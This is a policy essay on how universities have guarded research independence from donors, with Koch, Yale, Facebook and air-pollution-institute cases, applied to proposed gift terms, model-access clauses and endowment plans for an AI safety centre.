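Universities have tried to limit donors' influence by accepting money only on certain terms, publishing who gave it and refusing some of it. They have also put an independent body, or a second funder with different interests, between the donor and the scholars. The better rules kept donors from interfering in hiring or results, but had less effect on which questions got funded. Most were designed for donors whose power comes from money, whereas an AI company can also offer or withhold access to its models, computers and jobs.

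### Berkman Klein's funding rules

Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, takes money from companies and individuals only as gifts, with no promised products or results. Foundations may still pay it for specified work. According to its *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, corporate gifts in the past made up no more than 10 percent of its annual budget, and it now has no corporate funding. The center has not promised to keep corporate gifts at or below that level, so a future director could take more without breaking a rule.

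A gift without deliverables gives a company no contractual claim on the results, but the company can still stop giving, as Eli Lilly did to the Hastings Center. A low ceiling on corporate money weakens that threat, because a center that loses a tenth of its income can usually carry on. The ceiling protects individual projects less, because a center with an $8 million budget and a 10 percent ceiling could take $800,000 from one company and spend it all on a study that nobody else would fund.

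The ceiling also doesn't cover gifts from rich individuals. Berkman Klein's listed donors include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, who also backed the 2017 fund for AI ethics. An AI safety center could refuse all corporate money and still depend on gifts from people whose wealth is in AI shares. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving expects such wealth to be a main source of new philanthropy. A useful ceiling would count those gifts too, and would apply to each project as well as to the whole budget.

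Berkman Klein has an unusual source of company money that the companies did not choose to give. In some class actions, a court directs part of the settlement to organizations whose work benefits the people affected. The center received such awards from privacy suits against Facebook and Capital One and spent them on privacy research. But the awards are irregular. The latest came in 2017, and the center holds none now.

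The center names its donors and usually what each gift is for. But it gives no amounts and sometimes lets individual donors stay anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a donor pays for 2 percent of the budget or 40 percent. Virginia has a sensible rule for its public universities. LegiScan's *FOIA; public higher educational institutions, information related to pledges and donations* (2020) summarizes a bill that protects a donor's identity only if the donor asked for anonymity and the gift sets no terms directing academic decisions. An AI center could adopt the same rule and also disclose the value of donated computing and model credits.

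### Refusing the Koch money

The Charles Koch Foundation offered to support Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist whose work on the cost of American wars it admired. Kreps, who sat on the steering committee of Cornell's peace institute, offered to use the connection to seek a grant for the whole institute. Judith Reppy, for whom the institute is named, objected strongly, and the committee sided with her. Some members worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions. Others had heard that its representatives took part in seminars it funded, though members disagreed about whether that was bad.

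Harvard and MIT split the $3.7 million they accepted in 2017 almost equally and spent it on fellowships for young scholars, according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *New fellowship in Grand Strategy, Security, and Statecraft* (2017). Gage (2019), in *The Koch Foundation Is Trying to Reshape Foreign Policy. With Liberal Allies*, reported that the foundation by then insisted that "faculty call the shots". Stephen Walt, who directed the fellowship program with Barry Posen of MIT, told her that fellows didn't have to be "a card-carrying restrainer", someone who wants the United States to use its military less.

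The foundation had little need to choose the fellows because Walt and Posen were two of the best-known advocates of restraint. William Ruger, who led its foreign policy work, told Gage that he hoped to build "a robust restraint counterelite". Holman and Bruner described the same kind of selection among heart researchers.

Steven Miller was probably right that the money would have gone to other scholars if Harvard had refused it. But every university could make this argument at the same time, about any donor. The argument is also incomplete, because a program at Harvard gives a donor's cause more prestige than the same program elsewhere. Cornell protected its reputation by refusing, but its refusal probably had no effect on the field.

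An AI center would lose more by refusing donors. Most of the money in the large programs announced this year comes from Anthropic and Nvidia, and a center that declined their gifts might still need to ask Anthropic for access to its models. It is more practical to refuse particular terms than particular donors, but this requires knowing the terms.

### Gift agreements and who hires

In April 2018 George Mason University released older agreements with the Charles Koch Foundation after years of refusing. CBS News' *Documents show ties between Kochs and university* reported that the agreements let donors name two of the five members of the committee that chose each donor-funded professor. The donors had similar rights on boards that could recommend firing a professor. The university's president, Ángel Cabrera, had written in 2014 that donors don't decide who gets hired. After the release, he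 conceded that the agreements fell short of his standards of academic independence, but said the donors had not controlled the decisions. With two votes of five, the donors couldn't decide alone, but they needed to persuade only one of the other three members.

The foundation called the agreements "old and inactive", and a newer one supports its claim to have changed. The Charles Koch Foundation's *2018 George Mason University Economics Agreement* (2021), signed in March 2018, offered up to $5 million over seven years for three professors and left their selection to the university's "sole discretion". But the foundation kept some power through other terms. The university had to request each year's payment, and the foundation could refuse it. Only $333,400 was due soon after signing, so 93 percent of the money depended on later approvals. The university had to tell the foundation before making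 the agreement public. The agreement gave no rights to third parties, so the professors could not enforce the promise about hiring.

An internal review later found 44 potential violations of academic freedom and other standards in 29 of 314 agreements that supported faculty posts, according to the AAUP's *George Mason University's Donor Problem and the Fight for Transparency*. Bethany Letiecq, who wrote it, led the AAUP's campus chapter and was a party to the dispute, but she took the figures from a committee that also included administrators and an outside auditing firm.

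Publicity does not always stop a bad gift agreement. In 2016 the university published the terms of a $30 million gift to its law school. The terms required it to fund twelve new faculty posts for at least ten years and to notify the donor immediately if the dean changed. The faculty senate objected, but the administration went ahead. Secrecy did more damage with the older agreements, because nobody outside a small group could object.

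Students sued to open the records of the foundation that handles the university's gifts, and lost in Virginia's Supreme Court in late 2019. The legislature responded the next year with *Governing boards; additional duties; policy; acceptance of terms and conditions* (2020), a section of the Code of Virginia. It requires public universities to review and document gifts that direct academic decisions, as well as gifts of $1 million or more that create a new obligation for the university, other than scholarships. Anyone can request the terms under the state's open-records law. The law on gifts would fit AI gifts well, but it covers only Virginia's public universities.

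An old clause in a gift agreement caused trouble for a Yale program that had its own endowment. In 2006 Nicholas Brady and Charles Johnson gave $17.5 million to endow a program in grand strategy, the long-term planning of a country's foreign policy. The agreement called for a board of five outsiders to advise on appointments, but Yale never set it up. In November 2020 a professor who taught in the program published an article attacking President Trump. Brady complained that this was "not what Charlie Johnson and I signed up for", according to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *Grand strategy director resigns over donor involvement*. He eventually invoked the clause.

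The program's director was Beverly Gage, the historian who had written about the Koch grants. She had widened the course from great-power politics to include domestic policy and social movements. The donors could no longer take back the money, but *Beverly Gage resigns as Grand Strategy director over academic freedom concerns* (Yale Daily News, 2022) reported that a vice provost considered Yale legally bound by the clause to create the board. Yale then accepted Johnson's nominees, including Henry Kissinger, and Gage resigned as director.

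Yale's president apologized, and in 2022 the university began stating in its gift agreements that faculty and staff make all decisions about how to use a gift, according to Yale Daily News' *Salovey promises to clarify donorship protocols*. Harvard had adopted a policy in 2020 that donors who endow a chair cannot choose who holds it, according to Harvard Magazine's *New Harvard gift policy and more* (2020). Both rules would work for AI safety unchanged.

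### Pooled funds

A third party can collect money from several donors and choose the grantees itself, as the Social Science Research Council did with part of MacArthur's nuclear money in the 1980s. The council tried this again in 2018 for research on Facebook. Eight foundations funded it, including some with very different politics, such as the Koch foundation and the Omidyar Network. Social Science One, a group academics had formed to negotiate with the company, arranged access to data. Peer reviewers chose the projects without input from Facebook, according to Social Science Space's *SSRC, Social Science One Name Social Media Research Grantees* (2019).

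The project's funding was fully independent of Facebook, but the project failed because Facebook did not deliver the data in time. Nelson (2019) announced in *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had expected, which made some of the approved research impossible. Social Science One's European Advisory Committee called the substitute data "extremely limited in scientific value". Facebook released the full set in February 2020, months late.

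The Omidyar Network made its $1.35 million conditional on results and never released it, according to *Lessons learned and our continued pledge* (Drinkwater, 2020). The condition protected the funder but put no pressure on Facebook, which was not due to receive any of the money. The council still paid the scholars' grants in full.

AI companies already have a pooled fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with more than $10 million, and the Meridian Institute, an independent nonprofit, ran it. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the four companies' own association, has managed the fund since then (Frontier Model Forum, *AI Safety Fund*). In December 2025 the Forum announced more than $5 million for 11 grantees, four of them universities (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*).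 The grants look reasonable, and no evidence suggests that the companies favored their friends. But the fund had an independent manager for less than two years, because nobody had arranged for another independent body to take over.

### Funders who disagree

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies whether air pollution harms people. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates car exhaust, and carmakers have jointly funded it, an arrangement the institute's *HEI Sponsors* calls "balanced funding". One expert committee selects and oversees the studies, and another reviews the results. According to the institute's *About HEI*, both work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

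The arrangement has produced more than 390 projects, and some of their findings are inconvenient for a sponsor. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a study that found national exhaust limits had probably reduced premature births and similar harms, while local measures to reduce traffic jams had done little. The first result supports rules that cost the car makers money. The institute chose which studies to describe, but both sides have funded it for 45 years, and they probably would not have done so if either thought the other controlled the results.

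The arrangement works partly because each sponsor has a reason to watch the other, and each needs figures the other will accept when the agency sets a limit. It would work less well for a question that neither sponsor cares about, such as whether cities should have fewer cars.

The funders also have to disagree about the subject the center studies. The Koch foundation and the foundation of George Soros, a major donor to liberal causes, both helped to start the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, in 2019. They oppose each other on taxes and regulation, but both wanted fewer American wars, so having both as funders did not check the institute's main argument. Similarly, Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, but both would lose from a finding that companies should stop selling their most advanced models. An AI center would be better off combining a company's money with money from a regulator,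 a trade union, or an insurer that has to pay for accidents. Among current funders, New York State comes closest, since it will enforce a law on the companies its new center studies.

### Models, computers and jobs

A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election tested how much independence researchers gain by refusing a company's money. The academics worked with the company's own staff but refused any payment. According to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023), they had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed more than 500 hours of the project's meetings, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

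Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics controlled the design of the studies and the wording of the papers. Meta kept the raw data, could object on privacy or legal grounds, and would not let the academics invent new features and test them on users. Its staff also recommended finishing first the four experiments they expected to show the smallest effects. They had an innocent reason, since those experiments were the easiest to analyze. When one academic regretted not having data on who followed whom, a Meta researcher replied that it could have been done, and the academic answered that Meta had said no. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was a misunderstanding.

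The professors could turn down Meta's money because their universities had enough to pay for assistants and a publicist. Wagner doubted that researchers in poorer countries could do the same.

AI safety researchers depend on companies in much the same way. Charnock, Tlaie and O'Brien (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about it. The middle level allows partial access and substantial information. At the highest, evaluators can examine the model's internal workings and get comprehensive information.

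Companies also decide which subjects researchers can explore with their models. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) describes filters that block requests related to chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The filters serve a good purpose, but they also stop some legitimate scientists, who have no adequate substitute for the leading models. Even a biosecurity center with its own endowment could therefore need a company's permission to do its work.

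Donated computing gets around a cap on corporate cash. A center with a $3 million budget might limit corporate money to 10 percent, or $300,000, but accept $2 million worth of computing from a chip maker. Companies would then provide at least 40 percent of its resources, including the computing. Counting all corporate gifts toward the cap at market price would fix this.

The influence of future jobs is harder to guard against. A fellow at an arms control center in the 1970s might hope to work for the government, and a critic of one administration could wait for the next. A fellow who tests AI models may find that the few companies making them are also the most attractive employers, and no funding rule removes the temptation to soften criticism of them. Longer contracts, tenured posts and a rule requiring researchers to disclose job talks with any company they are studying would help a little.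 Nearly all the think tank analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed admitted to censoring themselves, but it is unknown how much the hope of a job leads AI researchers to do the same.

### A gift of $30 million

A $30 million donation to a university for an AI safety center would yield $1.35 million a year as a permanent endowment with a 4.5 percent payout. Spending it over ten years would provide $3 million a year before investment returns, or about $3.7 million with returns of 4 percent, though inflation would offset some of that gain. A third option is to endow half and spend the other half.

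| Plan | Yearly income for ten years | With 4 percent returns on the money being spent | Yearly income afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endow all of it | $1.35 million | $1.35 million | $1.35 million |
| Spend all of it | $3 million | $3.7 million | Nothing |
| Endow half, spend half | $2.18 million | $2.5 million | $0.68 million |

George Mason's proposal to the Koch foundation budgeted $1.5 million over six years for a junior professor, including summer pay, travel and help from graduate students, and $2 million for a senior one. That is $250,000 and about $333,000 a year. At those prices, the full endowment would pay for one senior and four junior professors and leave $17,000 a year for everything else. Spending the gift over ten years would pay for the same five people and leave about $1.7 million a year for fellows, engineers and computing. Prices have risen since 2018, so the same money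 would now pay for less.

AI may also change faster than an endowed chair can. A professor who gets tenure at 35 may hold the post for thirty years, and by 2040 a chair in the safety of today's language models could look as narrow as a chair in dial-up internet law would now. This is mostly a problem of wording, and a chair in a broader subject, in a computer science or philosophy department, would stay relevant longer. But the pace of change also means that the first decade of work matters more than it did in bioethics, where questions about consent and dying have changed slowly.

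Splitting the gift is probably best for a donor who is unsure how fast AI will develop. Half would endow two senior professorships, so those salaries wouldn't depend on renewals, and the other half would pay for research while governments and companies are still settling their rules. A donor who is confident that the next five years will decide most of what matters should spend faster and plan for the end of the funding, since some of the newest people were the first forced to leave when MacArthur stopped funding nuclear policy work.

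### Five clauses

The gift agreement could cover the main weaknesses in plain language. The first clause concerns the choice of topics:

> The donor sets the center's field as the safety and social effects of advanced AI. The center's faculty choose the questions, including whether companies should build or release a system at all, and may redefine the field every five years. The donor does not sit on, or choose members of, any body that hires, reviews or dismisses staff or advises on appointments.

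The clause has to cover minority seats on selection committees, as the George Mason case shows, and advisory roles, as Yale's board shows. The right to change the field's boundaries would have helped Gage when she widened her course. The clause can't stop a donor from choosing a center whose faculty already share the donor's views.

For publication, the agreement has to allow for some legitimate secrecy:

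Researchers publish when they judge the work ready. A company that supplied confidential data or model access may read a paper thirty days before publication and point out personal data, trade secrets or details that could help someone cause serious harm. If the company and the researchers disagree, an outside referee decides within another thirty days. The company makes no public statement about the findings before the paper appears. The center lists every project at the start and later reports what became of it.

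The time limits address the "review path" in OpenAI's grant terms, which has no published deadline. The list of projects would reveal unfavorable studies that are never published, a problem Oostrom found to be important in drug trials. The rule about statements comes from the election study, in which Meta wanted to release a statement by its executive Nick Clegg before the papers came out and held it back only after the lead academics objected. When Meta released it, the journal *Science* disputed its interpretation of the findings.

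A company that funds the center should also promise access to its models:

> The company gives the center a stated level of access to each model it sells, from release until the center's studies of that model end. It may not reduce access because of the center's findings. The center may use the gift to study other companies' models. If access is more than sixty days late, the company pays the affected researchers' salaries until access begins.

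The last sentence puts the penalty on the party that causes the delay because of the data Facebook failed to deliver. The center and the company could both use the three levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues to state what the company owes. Companies will resist the highest level, because anyone who copied a model's internal settings could run the model without the company. Researchers could work on secured computers instead, as long as they can run their own tests. A donor that makes no models can't offer any of this, so the center would need a separate contract with each developer.

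The university has to make promises too:

> The university pays the center $300,000 a year from its general budget and raises the amount in line with that budget. From the eleventh year, it also pays two junior professors whom the gift first supported. The faculty senate approves these promises before anyone signs, and the center's director reports each year whether the money arrived.

Cornell did not pay its contribution to its peace program, which shows why a yearly public report is needed. The senate's vote guards against the opposite danger, which arose at George Mason's law school when a donor's terms committed the university to twelve posts that other departments might have wanted.

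The last clause makes the others enforceable:

> The donor transfers the whole gift at signing. The university publishes the agreement and any later changes. Both the donor and the center's faculty may take a complaint to a named arbitrator. If the university breaks the agreement and does not fix the breach within a year, the remaining money goes to a second named university for the same purpose, never back to the donor.

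Under the Koch foundation's 2018 agreement, the donor could end the deal over a breach and recover the unspent money, but the professors could not enforce any of its terms. Ford had a similar remedy against Cornell, but using it would mainly have hurt the program. If an agreement names a second university to receive the money after a breach, the university that breaches the agreement bears the loss. The AI Safety Fund points to a related gap, so a pooled fund should likewise name a successor to its administrator.

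Companies may dislike paying everything at once, since yearly payments let them leave if the center wastes the money, but the arbitrator could deal with waste. If a university has to compromise, it should concede yearly approval last, because a company could then respond to a critical paper by declining the next request without giving a reason.
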